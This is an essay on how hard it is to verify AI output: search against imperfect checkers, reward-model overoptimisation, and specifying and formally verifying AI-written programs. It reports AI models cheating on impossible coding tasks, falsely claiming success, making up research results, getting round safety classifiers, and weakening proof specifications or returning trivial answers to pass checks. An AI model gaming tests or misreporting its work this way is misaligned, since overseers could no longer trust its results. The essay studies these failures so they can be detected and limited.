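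The reply works for halting programs because she can reject many of them and still find one she can check. It works less well when the best solutions are hard to understand, since she then has to choose between a worse solution and one she cannot check. It also assumes that she knows when she has failed to understand something, but a program with a well-hidden flaw may look as simple as the one that prints "hello". Wentworth argued that a supplier trying to get bad work past her would look for such flaws, while his critics expected her to recognise most of them once someone else pointed them out.

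### Too much computation, or nothing to compute

Two different obstacles can put a task outside NP. One is the amount of computation. Suppose an AI reports that exactly 4,812 combinations of parts from a large catalogue would make a working cooler. The woman with the hot bedroom can check each combination the AI lists, but that does not rule out a 4,813th. Unless she can question the AI over several rounds, the only known general check is to count again.

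Theorists believe that counting solutions is harder than finding one. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), nobody knows whether a fast algorithm can count the solutions of problems in NP. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also count the solutions of a 3-SAT formula faster, but they do not provide a faster way to check that a count is correct.

The other obstacle is that nobody can state what counts as a solution. In the discussion below *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth gives the example of searching for the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write a program that would recognise it. Even a perfect simulation of him would not be enough, he says, because what he values in the long run is not the same as what he says he wants or what he chooses. An AI could give him a mathematical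 proof that a certain fridge is best, but he could not tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about his values.

A commenter pointed out that this has little in common with counting. We can count solutions by trying every assignment and adding up those that work, if we have enough time. Nobody can describe such a procedure for the fridge. If Wentworth had a function that quickly scored how well each fridge suits him, the problem would be in P, because he could score every fridge in the shop and take the highest. All the difficulty lies in writing that function, which is the specification, and a faster computer does not help with that.

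In some of Wentworth's other examples, the criterion is clear but the evidence needed to apply it is missing. If a hundred workers each make one part of a product and the product fails, there is a fact about whose part caused the failure, but finding it may take a lot of work. Similarly, a biology paper's main result is either correct or not, but a reader often cannot tell which from the paper alone. More computation would not help here either, because someone has to take the product apart or repeat the experiment.

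### Air conditioners and the case for everyday delegation

People delegate all the time despite these obstacles, but Wentworth thinks they get worse results than they realise. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to remove them. Wentworth says that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, instead thinks checking is generally easy and delegation therefore generally works. Others in the discussion denied that Christiano believes this.

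The two had already argued over a real product. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a portable air conditioner rated an average of 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, so on a hot day warm air from outside leaks into the house to replace it. A second hose would largely prevent this by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Only four of the 104 reviews gave one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the leak.

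This is a milder version of the cooler without a hose, because the machine does cool the room overall. Christiano disputed how much the flaw matters. If it is 100 °F outside and 70 °F inside, and the exhaust leaves at 130 °F, the exhaust is 60 degrees hotter than the room and the outside air that replaces it is 30 degrees hotter, so the machine loses half its effect. Most people use these machines in milder conditions, and Christiano put the usual loss at 25–30% compared with a two-hose model. He thought many buyers would reasonably accept this for a machine that is easier to set up.

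Wentworth then looked into the official US rating, which does take the leak into account. It gives 80% of the weight to a test in which the air outdoors is only 3 °F warmer than the air indoors, and 20% to a test in which it is 15 °F warmer. The weighted average difference is only 5.4 °F, which makes a one-hose machine look better than it should. Christiano agreed that the test favored such machines and suggested that 10 °F would be closer to normal use, but he kept his estimate of the loss. He also argued that buyers overestimate the machine by only about 10%, because they judge it by how cool they and the room become, which already reflects most of the leak. Another commenter, who had spent an hour and a half reading about the subject, thought many buyers overestimated it by 20–30%.

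This example can support both sides. A buyer can tell within an evening whether her air conditioner cools her bedroom, though she could not have built it herself. But several capable people needed hours of reading to judge whether she should have bought a different one, and their estimates still differed by a factor of two or three. The official test did not settle the question either, because its result depends on the weather its designers assumed.

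Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. Shah argued that delegation needs checking to be easier than producing, but checking can still be hard. An unnoticed flaw in a fridge counts against his claim only if building a better fridge would have been easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter said that when they research popular products, they mostly find clever features they hadn't noticed, so a product can also be better than its buyer realises.

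Shah is right that the decision to delegate depends on whether checking the work is easier than doing it. But the decision to rely on the result also depends on how hard checking is in absolute terms. A bridge is easier to inspect than to build, yet the inspection can still miss a crack. Everyday purchases give limited evidence about such cases, because most hidden flaws in household goods cause only small losses or discomforts that buyers can tolerate. Wentworth adds that people readily outsource whatever is easy to check, so the properties that are hard to check become the bottleneck. If one of these is essential, success on the other properties does not make up for failing on it.

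### When checking is easy, and how to make it easier

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training AI: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. His "verifier's law" is that the better a task meets these conditions, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Solving a sudoku, building a cooler that is tested with a thermometer, and designing a new diet meet these conditions to very different degrees.

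| Wei's condition | Sudoku | Room cooler | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Takes seconds to check | Yes | No, half an hour | No, years |
| Many checks at once | Yes | Only with many prototypes | Only with many volunteers |
| Result tracks quality | Yes | Misses noise and damp | Weakly, as people differ |
| Solutions can be ranked | Hardly, a grid is right or wrong | Yes, by temperature | Yes, by health |

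One of Wei's own counterexamples is a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Checking every statement in an essay can also take longer than writing the essay. For other tasks, checking and solving take about the same time. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing your own.

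Wei is less convincing when he says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson's check is quick because it covers only part of what she wants. She can see that photos load, but not whether strangers can read her private messages or whether the site would keep working with ten times as many users.

Preparation can turn a slow check into a fast one. With an answer key, marking a competition problem takes no mathematical skill, and with a good set of test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. The preparation also takes time, so it is worthwhile if there are many candidates. If writing the tests takes ten hours and reading one program takes an hour, the tests start to save time with the eleventh program.

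An answer key can't exist until somebody has solved the problem, so an open research question has none. Tests can exist earlier, because a person can often state properties that a solution must have without knowing the solution. The woman who wants a cooler, for example, has her thermometer test even though she has no answer key.

As evidence for his law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular, so these results are mostly evidence about tasks that are easy to check. Successful training doesn't establish that a person should rely on a particular answer, since training can also teach reward hacking.

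### Measured gaps in language models

Researchers usually measure the generation-verification gap in language models by comparing how well a model generates answers with how well it verifies them, rather than how long each takes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish gaps in factual recall from gaps in computation, such as those for problems in NP, and gaps in aesthetic judgement. They measure factual recall by asking a model, in separate questions, to state a fact, confirm the correct answer, and reject a wrong one.

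When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, on a low reasoning setting, gave the correct score 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score, that Alice is right, and that the model judges each proposal separately. It accepts only Alice's in 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4% (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so they know to look elsewhere.

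The average of 80% and 88% is 84%, but it can't be compared directly with 50%, because a model that flips a coin would get half of the checking questions right and almost none of the scores. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what a trivial strategy would achieve, which leaves 34 points out of a possible 50, or 68%. The remaining gap is about half as large.

The gap between checking and producing an answer disappears for facts that are written about very rarely or very often. Models often could neither produce nor check winning lottery numbers, which few people write about, but they could do both for recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained smaller open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they learned to produce it, and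 with enough training most became as good at producing the facts as at recognising them. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognise them.

After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with an updated version, the models produced the new answer, but when asked to recognise the correct answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Similarly, on the weekly pop charts, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A checker like this catches careless errors more reliably than answers that were recently true.

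Small models showed a different mismatch. GPT 5.4 Nano sensibly declined most requests for facts it was unlikely to know, but still judged others' answers to the same questions. Compressing a large model into a smaller one also tended to preserve its ability to accept correct statements better than its ability to reject wrong ones. More reasoning did not close the gap in either direction. Davidson and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found no gap, or found that models were better at producing answers than at judging them.

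*Rubric Curriculum RL* looks for a gap in short stories, which have no correct answer. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) let a model write N stories from the same prompt and pick the best by comparing every pair. If Q is the quality of a story, the gap is

average Q of the story it picks − average Q of a single story,

and a model has a gap if this is positive for some N. With GPT-5.2 as the outside judge of quality, two small Qwen3 models both had one. It grew with N and was larger for the larger model.

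This definition is easy to meet, since a model that chooses only slightly better than at random will pass. Choosing also takes more computation than writing one story, because to choose among 16 stories the model has to write all 16 and make 120 comparisons. A positive gap shows that the model can recognise some of its better work, but not that it can do so with little computation.

Motwani and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn from its own judgement. When they trained a model against a fixed list of criteria, its score on the criteria rose steadily, but its stories did not consistently improve on the original model's. They got better results by having a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs, and by adding a new criterion every 100 training steps. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, even though the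 frozen copy that guided the training could not write that well.

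## What search does to an imperfect check

Motwani and colleagues trained a story-writing model against a fixed list of criteria, and its score kept rising even though its stories did not get consistently better. A check that works well for people in ordinary work can fail in the same way when a machine searches for outputs that score highly on it. Part of this failure follows from arithmetic and would occur even if the machine were not trying to exploit the check.

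### Rare successes

Let p be the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good candidates that the checker accepts, and f its false acceptance rate. Good candidates that pass make up a share pt of everything submitted, and bad candidates that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted candidates that are good is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the woman with the hot bedroom has a test that accepts 95% of good coolers and 5% of bad ones. One in five designs from an experienced engineer is good. The formula gives 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), so about 83% of the designs she accepts from him are good. She then asks a machine for something much harder, a silent cooler for a room without windows, and only one in 1,000 of its designs is good. With the same test, the formula gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), so only about 2% of the designs she accepts are good. Out of 1,000 designs,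 she will probably accept the good one, along with about 50 bad ones.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a design is good by t/f, which is 19 here. The engineer's designs go from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 19 to 4, while the machine's go from 1 to 999 to 19 to 999. For the machine's accepted designs to match the engineer's 83%, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.02%, a factor of 250, because the machine's starting odds are 250 times worse. In general, keeping the same share of good designs among those accepted requires f to fall in proportion to the starting odds. Improving t hardly helps, since it can only rise from 95% to 100%.

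Searching for longer does not help either. If the machine submits designs until one passes, that design has a 2% chance of being good whether it is the third or the three-hundredth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on AI-written programs. They had language models attempt simple programming tasks many times, used each task's original tests as the checker, and used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which passing programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

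The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts. This happens even if every attempt is independent, because some tasks are harder than others. If half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are very hard, with p = 0.001, while t stays at 95% and f at 5%, then 86% of the programs accepted after one attempt at each task are good, because most of them belong to easy tasks. Once every task has an accepted program, half of those programs belong to hard tasks, and the share that are good has dropped to 48%.

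Whether such a share is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted up to 8 for each wrong one that passed. If the penalty for a mistake is C, accepting a program is worthwhile on average only when the chance that it is correct exceeds C/(1 + C), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. At that penalty, each of the four models they compared did best with five attempts or fewer, even though computation was treated as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

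Newer models have made these particular tasks easy. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write programs for one of the same benchmarks. A language model that judged the programs without running them already picked a fully correct one for 34 of 40 problems, because most of the candidates were good. An imperfect check does little damage when p is that high. It does more damage on tasks that are hard for the newer model, and people most want a long search for those tasks.

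### Picking the highest score

So far the checker has only accepted or rejected. Many systems instead use best-of-N selection: they generate N candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Let P be a candidate's score and G its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. If the two together follow a bell curve, one can write

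G = rP + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is noise unrelated to any candidate's score. Choosing the highest P does nothing to Z, so the winner's Z is still zero on average, which leaves

expected true value of the winner = r × expected maximum of N scores.

Reddy M and Karmakar prove this and note that the maximum grows only like √(2 ln N). The table shows the winner's expected true value for a perfect check, checks at two levels of correlation, and a check that is perfect apart from rare, huge errors.

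| N | Perfect check | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

When a check's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, search still helps, but only half of the apparent gain is real. It also takes nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect check achieves with 10.

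In the last column, one reading in 1,000 is too high by a random amount far larger than any real difference between coolers. Such a reading is unlikely among 10 designs but practically certain among 10,000. The winner of the longer search is then whichever design had the largest error, so its quality is no better than average. This check is much better than the r = 0.5 check for a short search and much worse for a long one.

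*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It models a candidate's score as its true value plus an independent error, and examines how the average true value of accepted candidates changes as the passing score rises. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, because an extremely high score most likely comes almost entirely from one enormous error. When the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising, because an extremely high score most likely combines a high true value with a favorable error.

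Kwa and colleagues then examined two *reward models*, which are trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. That is reassuring about those two models, though both were fairly small. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a design may score higher by giving up something the check doesn't measure. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents the runaway failure they describe in training, but an error can still produce the highest score.

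### Reward-model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

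To measure the amount of search, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-N selection it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gain in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given reward model. They chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

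The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaks at about 150 candidates, for example, it reaches zero only at about 24 million, so best-of-N selection leaves a wide margin for error. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model towards higher scores and moves it much further, although its gains follow a slightly different formula and fall more slowly with distance.

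Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise, as in the bell-curve calculation. But that kind of noise cannot make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good, and a long search will then find answers far longer than anyone wants. Their experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when they compare answers, because the gold model is correct by definition.

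They also found that reward models trained on more comparisons withstood more search, but they had no clean formula for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a search that may move by a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The formula comes from a simplified model. In tests of how the best achievable gain depended on M, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted well, though a plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model.

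Once K exceeds log M, further search adds no gain and may make the result worse. Best-of-N selection has a divergence close to log N, so the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons increase the gain only modestly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

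Searching more candidates with an imperfect check can lower the true quality of the result, but does not always do so. Reddy M and Karmakar used short programs built from a few arithmetic operations, whose true scores, between 0 and 1, could be found by running them. Their deliberately shallow checker looked at which operations a program contained but not at what it did. In a small set of possible programs, the true score of the checker's top-rated program peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, where choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a much larger set, the true score levelled off instead of falling. With a stronger checker, the search kept finding better programs up to 4,096 candidates, the limit of the experiment, although by then it achieved only 59% of what running the programs would have.

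The bell-curve formula predicted the size of these losses poorly. In the larger set, the shallow checker's scores correlated with the truth at about 0.5, but at N = 4,096 it delivered only 32% of what a perfect check did. Correlation measures how well a checker does across all candidates, but the result of a long search depends on how well the checker ranks the few at the top.

### When there is no honest way to pass

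A system that knows the test can also aim to pass it, so the false acceptance rate depends on what the system submits as well as on the checker. Training can raise the rate too. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers would then encounter fewer mistakes but miss a larger share of them.

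Impossible tasks isolate this behaviour because no honest solution exists, so p is zero and every submission that passes is a false acceptance. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from impossible programming tasks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%.

The first figure comes from the model's system card, the developer's published report on its own tests of the model. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for five Claude models, with and without an instruction against cheating.

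| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview differ by only three attempts in the first column, and the table is weak evidence about which model cheats most by default. The effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few attempts. But an instruction does not always help. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Mythos Preview, reports that on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer, Opus 4.6 cheated at a rate of 24.0% without an instruction not to cheat and 31.6% with one. For Mythos Preview, the rate was 13.3% without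 the instruction and 3.8% with it.

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, so GPT-5.5 was markedly worse. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour. Anthropic counted attempts to cheat the tests, while Apollo counted false claims of success, so the two figures cannot be used to judge which company's model is more honest.

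Both companies have since released newer models, and some of the changes are for the worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. The independent evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how one counts the cheating. The higher figure would be unreliable anyway, because METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours. But since the way cheating is counted changes the estimate by a factor of about 25, the score means very little on its own.

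Rates in everyday use are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 tasks from the work of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This list of misbehaviour is narrower than OpenAI's and would not include a model quietly weakening a test.

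A hard research goal falls between everyday work and an impossible task. Suppose an AI honestly solves 10% of a set of hard problems, cheats on 45% of the rest, and every cheat passes the check. Then only 20% of the accepted solutions are real. If an instruction cuts the cheating rate to 12.5%, the share of real solutions rises to 47%. Nobody has shown that cheating rates from impossible tasks carry over to hard ones, but the example shows why a model's honesty matters most when it rarely succeeds.

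### Keeping errors tolerable

People can still use imperfect checks. A sensible person can limit the search, reject doubtful work and vary her tests, rather than accept whatever scores highest after an unlimited search.

Limiting the search is the simplest of these. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping early would have kept most of the gain and avoided the fall. Stroebl and colleagues' results support keeping searches very short when mistakes do serious harm. But short searches only suit problems where good candidates are fairly common. If one design in 1,000 is good, five attempts have a 0.5% chance of including one. If the search runs long enough to find one, more bad designs than good ones will pass the check unless it is very accurate.

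Rejecting doubtful work can help in the hard case if a stricter test removes bad candidates faster than good ones. Suppose the woman with the hot bedroom adopts a test that accepts only half of the good cooler designs but just 0.1% of the bad ones. When one design in 1,000 is good, 33% of those she accepts are good, up from 2%. She needs about twice as many designs to find a good one, which matters little if a machine can produce them easily. She can make the test stricter by demanding a higher score if its errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, this selects for the largest errors, and she would do better to ask for a different kind of evidence.

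Using different kinds of tests helps a lot when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three independent tests each accept 95% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, the share of good designs among those that pass rises from 2% with one test to 87% with all three. If 1% of bad designs pass all three because the tests share a weakness, that share is only about 8%. An air conditioner without an exhaust hose would pass a check by three thermometers on the same bedside table. A thermometer by the door, a humidity gauge and a night's sleep are much less likely to all fail for the same reason.

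Fixed tests also become less reliable as the system learns what passes, so updating them with real outcomes helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model in each, would raise the final gold reward by βd · log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and the extra rounds don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

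Reddy M and Karmakar tested the idea with searches that kept modifying a program to raise its score. With a checker that never changed, the final programs' scores were about 0.26 to 0.28 too high. Regularly running some of the programs and retraining the checker on the results reduced the excess to between zero and 0.04. This held even for a search that detected each update and switched to kinds of program the checker had not yet been trained on.

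In these experiments, the checker improved more from 300 outcomes for programs it had ranked highly than from 3,000 for random programs, because a checker's mistakes do damage among the programs it ranks highly. This advantage disappeared on real code when the checker was so weak that its top-ranked programs were uninformative. When language models were the judges, showing a judge a list of its past errors made it worse, while training a small separate model on the real outcomes to correct the judge's scores reduced the error by 59%.

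A programmer can get outcomes like these in seconds by running the code. For the cooler, each one costs a hot night.

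## Specifying programs for an AI to write

Even when we can run a program to see how it behaves, someone still has to decide what it should do. Programming is a good field for studying that decision because a programmer can write a specification precise enough for a computer to check programs against, and then look for bad programs that pass.

### Sorting a list

Suppose the organiser of a village race asks an AI for a program that sorts finishing times, and specifies only that "the output is in ascending order". Given the times 31, 27, 45 and 27 minutes, a program could return an empty list and still meet the specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would also meet it.

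She can fix the specification by adding "and is a permutation of the input", which means the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Now only 27, 27, 31, 45 passes. For every list of numbers, exactly one output passes, so she has specified what the program must return without saying how to find it.

The specification is short because it leaves the method to the AI. A crude program could try the numbers in every order until it finds an ascending one, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and repeatedly combines them, needs at most 69 comparisons for 20 numbers. Both programs meet the specification because it does not limit running time.

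It also leaves the order of equal items open. If each time has a name attached, and Ana and Ben both took 27 minutes, the program may list either first. The organiser needs to add a sentence only if she wants tied runners listed in the order they signed up, and another only if the program must finish within a second.

A specification becomes about as long as the code when the user wants many things that don't follow from a common rule. Suppose the program must also award prizes in 14 age groups with different cut-offs, and add a different penalty for each missed checkpoint. The AI cannot infer these details, so the specification has to list them all, and the program contains little more than the same list. This can happen with small programs too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a task whose specification defines the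 remaining area of a farm as ab − a − b + 1, and the program only has to return that formula.

### Is a detailed specification already code?

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that any specification precise enough to reliably produce working software will end up as code or something very like it. Her example is OpenAI's published specification for Symphony, a program that manages AI coding agents. OpenAI invited readers to have an agent build their own version from the specification in any programming language.

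The specification contains lists of database fields, algorithms in pseudocode, and a formula for how long the program waits before retrying after a failure. The wait is 10 seconds after the first failure and doubles after each further one, up to five minutes. This rule is hardly any shorter in English.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell from its specification. The result had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program, and Gonzalez compares lengthening it further to Borges's story about a map as large as the empire it depicts.

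One failed attempt in one language is weak evidence. Her other example, the file format YAML, is stronger. YAML has a very detailed specification and an official set of tests, yet most programs that read it depart from the specification somewhere. But people use those programs every day, which suggests that a program can miss part of its specification and still be good enough for most of its users.

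One reply to Gonzalez is that a specification can omit whatever the user doesn't care about and whatever the AI can find out for itself. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tested this on 72 code changes that developers at a company had made with an AI assistant. For each change, a language model read the developer's conversation with the assistant and the finished code, and wrote a specification in ordinary language. A second AI tried to rebuild the change from the specification and the existing codebase, without seeing the conversation or the finished code.

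Paltenghi and Chandra scored the rebuilt code out of 6, with up to three points for passing tests, two for meeting a separately written list of requirements, and one for an AI's overall judgement. The average was 5.06, and 54% of the rebuilt changes passed everything. The score changed when they asked for shorter or more detailed specifications, and when they used the summary the developer had written for colleagues.

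| Description given to the second AI | Average length in characters | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own summary | 2,129 | 4.23 |
| Short specification | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Standard specification | 6,960 | 5.06 |
| Detailed specification | 11,836 | 5.55 |

The standard specifications were about a sixth as long as the code, almost exactly Symphony's ratio. Gonzalez considers that long, while Paltenghi and Chandra consider it short. The tasks differed in how much the AI could look up. An agent changing an existing codebase can see how its programmers name things and how the parts fit together, so the specification only has to add facts such as which number stands for which kind of error. An agent building Symphony from scratch has no codebase to consult.

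The short specifications beat the developers' summaries of the same length, so a description's content mattered as well as its length. The detailed specifications did best, but they repeated 63% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, which is partly what Gonzalez predicted. The experiment made specification easier than it usually is, because the model wrote each specification after seeing the finished code. A developer without that code might not have known which facts to include.

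Another reply is that nobody has to write the whole specification in advance. Brooker argues in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* that software teams rarely know all their requirements at the start and discover many of them by showing users what they have built. A team can therefore write a rough specification, have an AI implement it, and revise the specification when the result disappoints. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has written for the blog of Kiro, a tool for working this way.

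This reduces how much the user must foresee, but she still has to notice what is wrong with each draft. The race organiser will notice an empty list at once, but she may not notice how tied runners are ordered until one of them complains. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, slow human work used to expose such gaps, for instance when a tester found a case nobody had described. An AI can now turn a vague idea into a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what the system should do.

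Comparing several drafts may not expose the gaps in a specification either. Paltenghi and Chandra had the AI rebuild each change three times. Pairs of failed attempts were almost as similar in their text as pairs of successful ones (0.86 versus 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). When a specification left something out, the AI tended to make the same wrong guess in independent attempts.

The replies answer Gonzalez's claim about length better than her claim that writing a good specification takes more thought than coding. She also argues that people who write one to save time will write a bad one. O'Reilly's article recommends asking one agent to draft the smallest safe specification and another to look for programs that would meet it while defeating its purpose. A person still has to judge the result, which the article counts as additional work.

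### Proving that a program meets its specification

The specifications for Symphony and in Paltenghi and Chandra's experiment are in ordinary language, so an AI can misread them. Formal verification removes this risk by using a specification in a language with an exact meaning and a mathematical proof that the program meets it. An AI can write both the program and the proof. For the sorting program, this works as follows:

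1. Someone writes the specification. It has a *precondition*, which says which inputs the program must handle (any finite list of numbers), and a *postcondition*, which says which outputs are acceptable (the same numbers in ascending order).
2. The AI writes a program. It might take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted.
3. The AI writes a proof. Its central claim could be that after k steps the first k numbers are in ascending order and the list still contains all the original numbers. The proof shows that this holds at the start and that each step preserves it. After the last step, it amounts to the postcondition.
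4. A proof-checking program confirms that every step of the proof follows.

If P is the precondition, Q the postcondition and C the program, the checker has established that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

A checked proof covers all lists, while tests can only try some. The user doesn't need to understand the program or the proof, and a longer search by the AI doesn't make the checker less reliable unless the checker itself has errors.

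The proof does not show that P and Q express what she wants. A proof for the specification that accepts an empty list would be just as valid. The proof also doesn't cover running time or tied runners unless the specification does. And if no input meets P, every program passes, because the formula only constrains what a program does on inputs that meet P.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do the second and third steps. They collected 12,504 formal specifications in the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean, and usually gave each of nine models five attempts per task. At least one model produced a verified program for 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks.

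The models sometimes tried to pass the check without solving the task. They could insert a command telling the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved, or replace the postcondition with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks by searching for them and preventing changes to the specification.

They then read a random sample of the successes, five for each language and task source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly proved that its program did something other than what the task's designers intended.

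Faulty specifications may be less common in the benchmark as a whole than among the specifications a model meets, because weak ones are easier to meet. If 10% of specifications are weak, and a model meets 90% of the weak ones but only 40% of the sound ones, weak specifications make up 20% of those it meets.

Training can make a model seek out such specifications. Tan trained a small language model on Dafny tasks, giving it a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification. On tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.58. Tan then looked at the programs and found one that simply returned zero. Its task was meant to be about packing cowbells into boxes, but the specification required only that the answer be at least zero.

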